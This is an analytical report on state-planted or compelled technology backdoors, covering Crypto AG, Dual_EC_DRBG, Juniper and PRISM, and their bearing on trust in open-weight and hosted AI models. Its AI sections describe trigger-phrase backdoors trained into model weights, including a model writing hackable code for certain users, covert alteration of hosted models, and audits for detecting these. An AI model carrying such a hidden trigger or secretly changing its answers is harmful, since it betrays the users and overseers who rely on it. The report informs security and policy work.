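# American and allied precedents for covert or compelled technology backdoors, and what they imply for trust in AI models

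## What counts as a state backdoor, and why past cases bear on AI models

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden behaviour in it, that users did not agree to and that someone else can exploit. Both criminals and governments plant backdoors. A government can also pay for one, demand one by law, or take over one that somebody else planted. Since the 1950s, the United States and its allies have obtained hidden access to products that people around the world bought and trusted, including cipher machines, an encryption standard and email services.

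Chinese AI has made that history relevant again. Since 2025 the strongest AI models that anyone can download have come from Chinese developers, and American companies use them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly warned against the practice, comparing it to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee had called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two committees argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and choices of whoever trained it, and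 that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing. Seven senators had already cited the removal of Huawei equipment, according to Lawfare, and a defence bill required models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

Much of this case concerns what Beijing could do to a supplier within its reach. A buyer who finds it persuasive also has to ask what Washington has done with suppliers within its own reach. Leaks and technical investigations have exposed a good deal of this, so the buyer has evidence to go on. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the American warnings as a campaign to frighten buyers away, much as one would expect from that newspaper. But F5, a network-security vendor with no such allegiance, notes that worries about undisclosed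 training data and opaque training also apply to American models that customers can reach only over the internet.

### Five routes to hidden access

Secrecy separates a backdoor from a weakness that everyone can see. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, pressed for shorter keys in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that IBM had first planned with 64-bit keys. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and the compromise was 56. Many people suspected that only the NSA had the computers to break keys of that length. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) does not count the cipher as a case of surreptitious sabotage, because the key length was always public.

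Governments have gained access that users could not see by five routes:

- Secret ownership: an intelligence service buys the manufacturer and decides what it sells, as the American and West German services did with Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.
- A weakened standard: a government gets a flawed design into a public specification, and companies then build it into their products in good faith. The example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator designed at the NSA which, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) put it, is mathematically guaranteed to have a skeleton key.
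- Unauthorised code: someone alters the product without the maker's permission, as an intruder did in 2012 to the firewalls of the American company Juniper Networks.
- Compelled access: a legal order makes a company hand over data it already holds or can reach. The NSA's PRISM programme collected emails and messages from Microsoft, Google and others in this way, under a law known as Section 702.
- Compelled alteration: a legal order makes a company change its product so that access becomes possible, which is what the FBI sought from Apple in 2016 over the phone of one of the San Bernardino attackers.

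When a state is behind them, secret ownership, weakened standards and unauthorised code are covert sabotage, in which the state secretly weakens a product or standard, with or without the maker's knowledge. Compelled access fits the definition of a backdoor only loosely, because the product does not change, the company's lawyers know about the order, and the data leaves through a channel the company built for its own use. The user, however, cannot see the order. Compelled access still belongs in the comparison because foreign customers whose messages end up with an intelligence agency may not much care how the agency got them, and because it carries over most directly to AI services.

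### Random numbers, signatures and "nobody but us"

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a long string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, but each extra digit doubles the number of possibilities while adding very little to the legitimate user's work. Schneier and colleagues say this imbalance is why attackers look for another way in, and the process that generates keys is an attractive target.

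An encryption key protects a message only if nobody else can guess it. Computers follow instructions, so they can't easily produce unpredictable numbers on their own. Instead, they collect a small amount of unpredictable data, such as the timing of keystrokes, and use it as the secret starting value for a program called a pseudorandom number generator. The program turns that value into a long stream of numbers that look random, and the computer uses some of them to make keys. Anyone who can work out the generator's internal state can compute the numbers that follow, including future keys, and decrypt messages without breaking the cipher.

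Weak randomness can make encryption keys guessable, as an accident in 2006 showed. A volunteer maintaining OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for the Debian operating system removed some lines that a debugging tool had flagged as probable bugs. Those lines supplied most of the unpredictability in the keys. Without them, there were only 32,768 possible starting values (15 bits), few enough for an attacker to list the resulting keys in advance. Debian distributed the flawed version from September 2006 to May 2008, and the keys it produced looked normal to users.

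Code signing is meant to show that software comes from its supposed publisher. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the customer's computer checks it before installing the software. The check fails if someone has changed the program in transit. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) report in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that they loaded their own altered software onto a Juniper device they had bought. They had to adjust an ordinary checksum but did not need a valid signature, because the device had no code-signing certificate installed. Even when a signature is checked, it certifies only the software's origin. It gives no assurance about what the code does, and it does not protect against someone who tampers with the source before the publisher signs, or who steals or forges the means of signing.

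An agency that plants a weakness in a product, or finds one and keeps quiet, faces the objection that its own country's citizens, banks and armed forces use the same product. The NSA's answer is called NOBUS, for "nobody but us", the claim that only the agency that planted or found a weakness can exploit it. In *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan traces the claim to several American advantages, including cables that run through American territory, companies subject to American law, and enormous computing power. He quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, on how the agency applied it. Hayden reasoned that if exploiting a flaw still took "four acres" of supercomputers in the basement, the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get the flaw fixed.

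Some NOBUS claims have mathematical support. Dual_EC_DRBG is predictable only to someone who knows a particular secret number, and as far as anyone has publicly shown, an outsider could recover that number only by solving a problem whose difficulty much of modern cryptography relies on. The Debian flaw had no such protection, so anyone who noticed it could use it. Even with mathematical support, a NOBUS claim also depends on keeping the secret number safe and judging what rival agencies can do. Buchanan considers that judgment difficult even in the years when the approach worked well. Checkoway and colleagues drew a further weakness from the Juniper case, which is that an intruder who can replace the algorithm's built-in constant with their own doesn't need the original secret number.

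### Open-weight and hosted models

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets through training. Another program reads the file and uses it to turn a user's text into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, so users' prompts pass through those servers. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are hosted.

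A developer's nationality is separate from how its models are delivered, though people often conflate the two. American developers also publish some open-weight models, and DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, points out that when Germany's data protection authority objected to DeepSeek in 2025 and Italy's regulator blocked it from processing Italians' data, they were acting against the hosted service, which sends what users type to China. The same company's weights, run on a user's own server in Frankfurt, send no data anywhere.

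Downloaded weights are a file of numbers that cannot send data out by itself, so any tampering with them has to work through the model's behaviour. In the simplest version, a saboteur trains the model to act normally until a trigger (a certain phrase or situation) appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole. A model that its owner has connected to the internet could also be trained to send data out, though a network monitor might catch this. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a test in which a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba made an application 19% more likely to be hackable when told that it was for an American defence contractor. The result does not show that anyone planted this behaviour.

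Access to a model's weights does not settle whether it contains a backdoor. The developers of the leading Chinese models withhold their training data, as the business news outlet KrASIA noted in August 2026, so outsiders cannot check what the models were trained on. Researchers who study the models told KrASIA that they were sceptical of the backdoor fears but would not rule out a backdoor. Fedasiuk wrote in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model is free of one. The security firm Origin cited Dual_EC_DRBG as the precedent for this kind of tampering when it set out to train a hidden trigger into a harmless open model. The comparison fits in at least one respect, because Checkoway and colleagues found that no test could distinguish the output of Juniper's firewalls after the intruder's change from the output before it.

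Tampering can also happen after release. People copy, compress and retrain published weights before using them, and Ferrari treats interference during these steps as a supply-chain risk, distinct from anything the original developer did.

Hosted models carry different risks, starting with the exposure of what users type. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI could comply because it had the conversations on its servers. That order was public, but an intelligence agency could seek the same kind of records under a secret order.

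The operator can also change a hosted model at any moment, and customers may have no way of noticing. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Users noticed because the replies were so strange, but a subtler change is much harder to see. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) considers the case where a service's configuration drifts while the provider keeps the same dated label on it.

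Outsiders can audit an AI provider up to a point. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical audit of 200 requests that looks for a provider answering one request in ten with a different model from the one the customer chose, which no single answer would reveal. In 13 of 16 test settings, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time. But the tests covered services claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, both open-weight models, so the auditors could score the answers on their own hardware. Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model. A change aimed at a single customer would be even harder to find, because other customers' audits would not detect it.

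Governments can quickly interfere with hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) could only infer that the department had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans read too much into the episode. He argues that the shutoff was brief, that it was a hasty reaction to a reported way round the models' safeguards, and that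 a White House intent on coercing allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it. He may well be right about the motive, and an order to deny service is very different from an order to spy or to alter answers. But the episode shows that an unpublished letter from Washington can change what a hosted model does for users everywhere within a day, whereas a copy of the weights already on a user's own server would have kept running.

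### Five questions for every case

Crypto AG sold machines to governments, and PRISM collected data from email accounts. Cases this different are easier to compare with each other, and with an AI model, if we ask the same questions about each: who was targeted, whether the maker knew, whether the law required the access, how long it stayed secret, and who else got in.

Four of these have close counterparts in Schneier and colleagues' scheme for comparing sabotaged cryptography. On targeting, they distinguish a change to one user's copy, which harms that user, from a flaw in a mandatory standard, which harms everyone who follows it. Targeting matters to buyers because it affects who is at risk. If an agency aims only at foreign governments, a foreign ministry has good reason to change supplier, but an American shop has little.

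Whether the maker knew about a backdoor affects how far customers can rely on its assurances. Schneier and colleagues count the people who must know the secret, since each of them might reveal it. A maker that does not know can honestly deny that the backdoor exists, so its denial gives customers no evidence either way.

This report adds the legal question to their scheme, which deals with technique, because so much of the argument against Chinese models rests on what Chinese law obliges companies to do. A company can refuse a request for help, but its only recourse against a binding order may be a court, and it may not have even that. An order does leave a record, however, which a judge or a later leak can reveal.

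Schneier and colleagues suggest assessing secrecy by how long a weakness went unnoticed. This measure only includes weaknesses that somebody eventually found, so an average of the known cases probably makes detection look quicker than it is. That bias is hard to correct.

The last question tests the idea of NOBUS ("nobody but us"). Schneier and colleagues distinguish the saboteur, who plants a weakness, from the attacker, who uses it, and ask how much control the saboteur has over who can be an attacker. That control is high for Dual_EC_DRBG and low for the Debian flaw. In its simplest form, a trigger phrase trained into an AI model would work like a password, and anyone who stole it or happened to type it could use the backdoor.

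## Crypto AG: secret ownership of a cipher-machine maker, 1950s to 2018

American intelligence agencies shaped what Crypto AG sold from the 1950s until 2018. The company, based near the Swiss town of Zug, made cipher machines for foreign ministries, armies and embassies, and from 1970 the CIA owned half or all of it. The public had no firm evidence of this until February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on internal histories from the CIA and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND. The fullest technical account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, who advised the journalists. The operation was codenamed Thesaurus until 1987 and Rubicon afterward.

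Much of what follows therefore rests on the agencies' own accounts of their success. The journalists did not publish the CIA history, which runs to almost 100 pages. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, the GPDel, obtained a copy for its inquiry. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the delegation said it had no doubt that the document was genuine but had found some details about Switzerland demonstrably wrong.

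### Hagelin's understanding with the Americans

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune during the Second World War by selling the US Army a cipher-machine design, from which American factories built 140,000 machines. He became friends with William Friedman, one of the army's leading codebreakers. After the war most governments used Hagelin's equipment, and American and British codebreakers could read their messages. His next model, the CX-52, threatened to end that access because its wheels moved irregularly, which defeated every existing method of attack.

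In 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only machines the Americans could break, which they called "readable", and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones. Hagelin would receive $700,000. Friedman's superiors did not trust Hagelin and rejected the plan, then rejected a revised version in 1951. Hagelin acted as if they had agreed. He told the Americans who his customers were, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to study. Crypto Museum calls this a gentleman's agreement, but the US government could also have ruined Hagelin's sales by releasing its large stocks of surplus wartime machines.

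The CIA put the arrangement in writing in November 1960. It paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. He could sell anything to NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, while a chart attached to the contract governed sales to everyone else. In 1963 the CIA and the NSA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different guidance on using the machines securely, so a customer could weaken a decent machine by following its manual.

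Up to this point, the agencies had mostly kept strong machines away from certain countries. Then Crypto AG had to move from mechanical wheels to electronic circuits or lose business, but its engineers had almost no experience with electronics. The NSA designed the encrypting part of the company's first electronic model, the H-460, which let the agency build in a weakness from the start.

### How a rigged machine could pass inspection

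A machine of this kind turns a message into ones and zeros and combines it with a keystream, which is another long sequence of ones and zeros. The machine flips each message digit that lines up with a 1 in the keystream and leaves the rest unchanged. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produces the same keystream and flips the digits back. An eavesdropper who can predict the keystream can decrypt the message the same way.

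The H-460 and its successors used shift registers to generate the keystream. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 1 or a 0. At every step the contents move one place to the left, and the digit that drops off the end becomes output. The machine fills the empty cell on the right by adding the digits from chosen cells and writing 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The key sets the starting contents.

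A simplified example, not a real Crypto AG design, uses a register with four cells that starts at 1000. If the first and second cells determine each new digit, the register outputs 100010011010111 before repeating. Fifteen digits is the longest cycle that four cells can produce this way. If the first and third cells determine each new digit instead, the output repeats after only six digits, 100010. The two machines differ by one wire but have the same parts and key length.

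Hackaday's *Project Rubicon* (2020) says, roughly, that the H-460's generator repeated at a known interval. But a competent customer would look for short cycles, so the NSA needed a less obvious flaw. Its mathematician Peter Jenks had already worked on the mechanical CX-52, which produced a short cycle if the user set it up badly. He lengthened the cycle but made the wheels move in a way that looked random and that he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the modified machine as more secure, and orders came in. Jenks then applied the same idea to shift registers, which, according to Crypto Museum, looked robust to anyone who did not know exactly where the weakness was.

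GEA-1, a later cipher from a different source, shows more clearly how a long key can hide how few possibilities an attacker has to search. It protected mobile data in the early 2000s, using three shift registers and a 64-bit key. Researchers found that the registers interact with the way the key is loaded, reducing its effective length to 40 bits. Schneier (2021), in *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1*, reported that they considered this "highly unlikely to occur by chance". A computer testing a billion possibilities a second would need nearly 600 years to try every 64-bit key, but about 18 minutes for 40 bits. As with Debian's flawed keys, a customer who examined samples of the output would see nothing wrong.

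With one known exception, the backdoor in the machines was a weakened algorithm, and reading the traffic still took mathematics and computing power. No secret password kept other people out, so anyone skilled enough could find the same weakness. Some journalists later wrote that the machines sent the secret key along with each message, but Crypto Museum knows of only one that did, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280, which hid the key in the signal that synchronised the two ends.

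### The purchase of June 1970

In 1967 French and German officials offered to buy the company from Hagelin, who was then 74. The Americans liked the idea but wanted to exclude the French. On 4 June 1970 the BND bought the shares for 25 million Swiss francs (about $7 million), and eight days later it transferred half of them to the CIA. Each agency paid half the price.

The new owners hid their ownership by holding bearer shares, which belong to whoever has them, through a Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee. The law firm did not know about the BND, and the trustee did not know about the CIA. Siemens, the German electronics company, advised on new products and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. When the CIA brought in Motorola to help with a later model, it let Motorola's chief executive believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG.

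The chief executive of Crypto AG and a few others knew the truth, but most of the engineers did not and kept trying to make the machines better. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, strengthened the CSE-280 for the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic. The chief executive fired him in 1977, although the NSA and CIA thought an aggrieved former employee would be dangerous. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation, cooperated with it, and left of his own accord for reasons of conscience. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined the company in 1978, designed a data encryptor that the NSA could not break. By the time the NSA had a weaker chip to put in it, 50 strong units were too far along the production line to stop, and the owners allowed their sale because the buyers were banks.

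After that, the owners wanted a mathematician who knew the secret. They recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish professor, with help from Swedish intelligence, and he stayed until 1995. He replaced his colleagues' strong designs with ones that could be broken, and found explaining the changes to them the hardest part of his job. Most of the staff who vouched for the machines did so in good faith.

### Secure machines for some, readable ones for others

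The owners had several reasons for making both secure and weak versions of the machines. NATO members were to receive secure ones because they needed protection from Soviet codebreakers. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral, were also to receive secure machines. The operation needed help from Hagelin, who insisted on this for both countries, and from Widman, who insisted on it for Sweden. Swiss authorities were further protected because they could examine the machines they bought and even influence the design. GPDel concluded that Crypto AG had never supplied them with weak machines.

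Allied customers did not stay protected for long. The NSA wanted to sell almost everyone machines whose messages it could read, while the BND objected to spying on its partners this way. Over the years the NSA removed Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Belgium from the list of countries that received secure machines. In the late 1980s its targets also included the Vatican and South Korea.

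Crypto AG sold to well over 100 countries, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020), though the Soviet Union and China were not among them. Crypto Museum puts the company's peak share of the world market for cipher equipment at 80 to 90%. By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted. Without control of the company, it would have read an estimated 29% or less. By about 1980 it could read 96% of intercepted traffic from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate, the figure was about 7%. In 1988 the operation yielded 19,000 Iranian messages, or 80 to 90% of Iran's total.

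These numbers come from the agencies' internal documents, and nobody outside can check them. They also measure how many messages were read, not whether reading them improved decisions. According to DW, the decrypts provided information about events including the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979 and the bombing of a Berlin disco in 1986. The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) reported that the machines were also used by South American military governments, including those that took part in Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents. Kornbluh (2020), an analyst at that archive, asks what American officials knew about these governments' crimes, and when.

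### Customers who noticed and stayed

Customers repeatedly found weaknesses in the machines. Italy and Egypt found one in the H-460 by 1976, and in 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two Crypto AG employees how to break another model. In February 1979 a Crypto AG engineer, Jürg Spörndli, worked out that he could break the company's flagship HC-500 series if he knew 100 characters of the original message. The Argentine navy discovered the same flaw that June and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires.

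Crypto AG usually replied by admitting the fault and fixing it. The NSA would supply an improved algorithm that resisted the customer's attack but that the NSA could still break with more computing power. Widman was particularly good at this. He told customers that the weak designs dated from before his time, which was true, and that he would now fix them. After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines realised that someone had been reading their messages and called him in. They went on buying from Crypto AG after he told them that the enemy had broken their old analogue voice scramblers and that the HC-500 machines were safe.

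Switching suppliers would not necessarily have helped Crypto AG's customers. When Egypt lost patience with the company, it turned to Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm that the BND also controlled. Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other makers that Western services owned or influenced, including Siemens, Philips and Motorola. In 1984, at the NSA's prompting, Philips replaced the Data Encryption Standard in a pocket device with a cipher that was probably much weaker, according to ScienceBlogs' *How the NSA weakened an encryption device*. Gretag was the main exception, and the services used price cuts and smear campaigns against it.

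Some customers also saw an advantage in the flaws. In 1979 the Argentine navy accepted the NSA's fix, but it mainly wanted to read its neighbours' messages and to have Crypto AG promise not to warn them.

After his dismissal, Frutiger told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and were weakening the machines it exported. The police consulted the army's signals office, which only managed to get a suitable machine, from a neighbouring country, in 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It had found that the circuits did not match the user manual, which was suspicious but could have been a mistake.

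### Hans Bühler and the German exit

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's top salesmen, on charges that included spying and bribery. The Iranians did not mention rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that they had probably wanted to use him to bargain for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Bühler was detained for about nine months before Crypto AG paid $1 million in bail. The BND secretly provided the money, after the White House stopped the CIA from contributing half.

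Back in Switzerland, Bühler told the press that his employer had rigged its machines for German and American intelligence. Crypto AG fired him, again against its owners' wishes. The federal police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994, but only two of them could report any tampering. The police could trace the company's ownership only as far as Liechtenstein, and they closed the case in May 1995 without finding out who owned it.

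The affair frightened the Germans. They already disliked targeting their European partners, and the company had stopped making money. They agreed to sell in December 1993, and the CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994 after paying $17.1 million for their half. The CIA maintained that it kept sharing the intelligence with the Germans, but a BND officer said the Americans altered some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read the messages.

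In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the most damaging evidence up to then. Its reporter Scott Shane had obtained minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola where an NSA cryptographer discussed new machines with Crypto AG's staff. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the allegations as pure invention. Der Spiegel published its own report in 1996. Yet *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*, which Schneier wrote years before the final disclosure, quotes a prospectus in which the company still boasted of relations with customers in 130 countries.

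Technology ultimately did the most harm to the business. Strong published ciphers became available in cheap software and governments learned to build their own systems, so Crypto AG, which made specialised machines, lost its value to the CIA. The company sold its product lines in January 2018, and its legal shell was liquidated in October 2019. One buyer, a Swedish entrepreneur who may not have known about the CIA's role, lost his export licence after that role became public, and his new company laid off 83 of its 85 staff.

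### What Swiss intelligence knew

The 2020 disclosure led the GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, to open an inquiry. That November, it reported that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. The service did not intervene. It collected technical details so that it could read the traffic itself, and later did so with American consent.

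During the police investigation of 1994 and 1995, the service told the police that it had no indication that foreign intelligence was behind the company. Only the chief and one or two others in the service knew the secret at any given time. They kept it from their military superiors, from parliament's overseers and from every defence minister before Viola Amherd, who learned of it in August 2019. In 2017 the head of the successor agency refused even to accept a written note on the subject. According to the CIA history, Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister in the 1990s, learned the truth from a member of Crypto AG's board. Villiger told the inquiry that he did not remember this, and the GPDel could not establish what the two had said to each other.

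Crypto AG helped the Americans because its owners told it to, not because a law required it. Swiss law can treat spying on other states from Swiss soil as a crime, but the GPDel concluded that the arrangement was lawful once the Swiss intelligence service joined in. It also concluded that Switzerland therefore shared responsibility for the arrangement. Foreign customers had trusted the machines partly because Switzerland was neutral.

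The GPDel concluded that a government should buy encryption only from domestic makers whose work it can inspect. Being able to inspect the work matters more than buying from a domestic maker. Omnisec, another Swiss firm, had sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies and to the bank UBS, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Crypto Museum lists Omnisec among the firms that the CIA owned.

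Several countries besides Switzerland could exploit the weakened machines. From 1976, Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged details of the weakened algorithms through a secret alliance called Maximator. Britain and Israel could also read some of the traffic. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA refused to help the British during the Falklands War, and they learned how to break Argentina's machines from the Dutch navy. Most of these countries were friendly to Washington, so the damage to American interests was small. But the weakness was never one that "nobody but us" could exploit, and the GPDel's files show Warsaw Pact services trying to obtain the machines through intermediaries in 1988.

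### ANOM and the exploding pagers

Two later operations also relied on a company that hid its true nature. In one, ANOM sold phones with an encrypted messaging app to organised criminals. The FBI took control of ANOM in 2018 through an informant who was developing the product, and ran it with the Australian Federal Police. The app secretly attached a key to every message so that the police could read a copy. Criminals had bought about 12,000 phones by June 2021, when the police revealed the operation and announced more than 800 arrests. Unlike Crypto AG's owners, who sold to governments and meant to keep their secret for good, the police aimed ANOM at suspected criminals and always intended to make arrests, which would expose the operation.

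In September 2024 thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the attack. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Budapest firm had made them under licence. News reports identified that firm as an Israeli front. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the batteries. The devices could be used as weapons only once, whereas Crypto AG's machines were valuable only as long as customers kept using them.

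## Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakened random-number standard, 2004 to 2014

The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG and could weaken that one company's machines, whereas a weakened standard affects every company that follows it, and none of them has to know about the weakness. In June 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for the US government's computer systems, approved four pseudorandom number generators. Three used ordinary ciphers and hash functions (functions that scramble any input into a number of fixed length). The fourth, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and used the mathematics of elliptic curves, which cryptographers mostly use for exchanging keys and signing messages.

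Dual_EC_DRBG was an odd choice for a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Cryptography Engineering) that it ran up to a thousand times slower than the alternatives. Designers usually justify such slowness with a mathematical proof of security, but NIST did not supply one.

### Two points and a secret number

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b. The coordinates are whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, much as hours wrap around at 12. A simple rule adds any two points on the curve to give a third. If P is a point and s is a number, sP means s copies of P added together. A computer can compute sP quickly even when s has 256 binary digits, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP on an ordinary computer.

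The Dual_EC standard publishes two fixed points, P and Q. The generator's secret internal state is a number, s. To produce output, the generator computes sQ and takes its x-coordinate, written x(sQ). It drops the first 16 of the 256 bits and releases the other 240. The next state is x(sP).

An eavesdropper who sees the output therefore knows most of x(sQ) and wants x(sP). If P and Q had nothing to do with each other, that would be no help. But on this curve there is always some number d for which P = dQ, and anyone who knows d can compute

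d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of the result is the generator's next state. With that state, the eavesdropper can run the generator and predict all its later output.

Finding d from the published points requires solving the hard problem described above. Whoever creates the points can avoid this by choosing d first and using it to calculate one point from the other.

The 16 missing bits are a small obstacle because there are only 65,536 ways to fill them in. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014), a study of real software that used the generator, explains that about half of these completions do not correspond to any point on the curve. Each of the others gives two points, but both lead to the same next state, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. The attacker computes each candidate's next output and keeps the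 one that matches the generator's real output. According to Cryptography Engineering, older designs of this type released only half to two-thirds of the bits, which would have made the search hopeless.

### The trapdoor in small numbers

The same trick works in ordinary arithmetic with small numbers, using powers in place of multiples of a point. Suppose we work modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Let h = 5 stand for Q, and let d = 3 be the designer's secret. The designer computes g = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and uses 10 as P. The standard lists 5 and 10, while the designer keeps 3 secret.

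Now suppose the victim's generator is in state s = 4:

- The output is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4. (It is a coincidence that this equals the state.)
- The next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.
- The next output is 5¹⁸, which leaves 6.

The attacker sees only the first output, 4, and raises it to the power d, which is 3. The result, 64, leaves a remainder of 18, which is the victim's next state. The attacker then computes 5¹⁸ and gets 6, the victim's next output, before the victim has produced it. This works because (5⁴)³ equals (5³)⁴, and 5³ is g.

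With numbers this small, anyone can find the secret by listing the remainders left by successive powers of 5, which are 5, 2, 10 and so on. The third matches g, so d is 3. In the real generator, d has about 256 binary digits, which makes such a list infeasible. The NOBUS claim for Dual_EC rests on this difficulty, but the intruder in Juniper's firewalls avoided having to find d by replacing Q.

### How the NSA's points became mandatory

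Bernstein and colleagues pieced together the history from standards documents and from emails that NIST later released. By 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well advanced on its own random-number standard, which did not include Dual_EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft. Only the American delegation objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC with the same P and Q that NIST later adopted. In 2005 ISO published a standard that included the algorithm.

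NIST presented Dual_EC to the public at a workshop in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust described the generator, saying that it offered "increased assurance" in exchange for its slowness. None of the workshop documents named a designer. John Kelsey of NIST, one of the standard's two listed authors, lacked the background for this kind of mathematics. In a note in an internal draft, he asked for someone who had it, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", to check what he had written.

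In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was, in essence, the public key for some random private key, which meant that it had been derived from a secret number. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. The other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

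Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft cryptographer, reported the possible trapdoor in 2005 to the American committee drafting a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification. It also said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own points. NIST then added an appendix explaining how to generate new points, but advised against doing so, and its certification rules accepted only the NSA's points. A company that wanted to sell certified products to the federal government could leave Dual_EC out, but could not make it safe by generating its own points.

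Reviewers found a separate flaw before the standard was final. In March 2006 the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST that the output was biased, so an attacker could guess upcoming digits slightly better than chance. Two Dutch researchers strengthened his result in May. The obvious fix, releasing far fewer digits at each step, would also have closed the trapdoor. NIST approved the generator in June without correcting the bias.

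A revision in March 2007 made the trapdoor easier to use. Programs could mix extra input, such as the time, into the generator's state whenever they asked for random numbers. Under the 2006 rules this often defeated the attack. An attacker who had seen one block of output could work out x(sP) but not the old state, s, and the generator mixed the new input into s. The 2007 version updated the state to x(sP) before mixing in the extra input, so the attacker only had to guess that input. The official purpose was to protect the latest random number if somebody stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have achieved this without helping an attacker.

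### A patent and a conference talk

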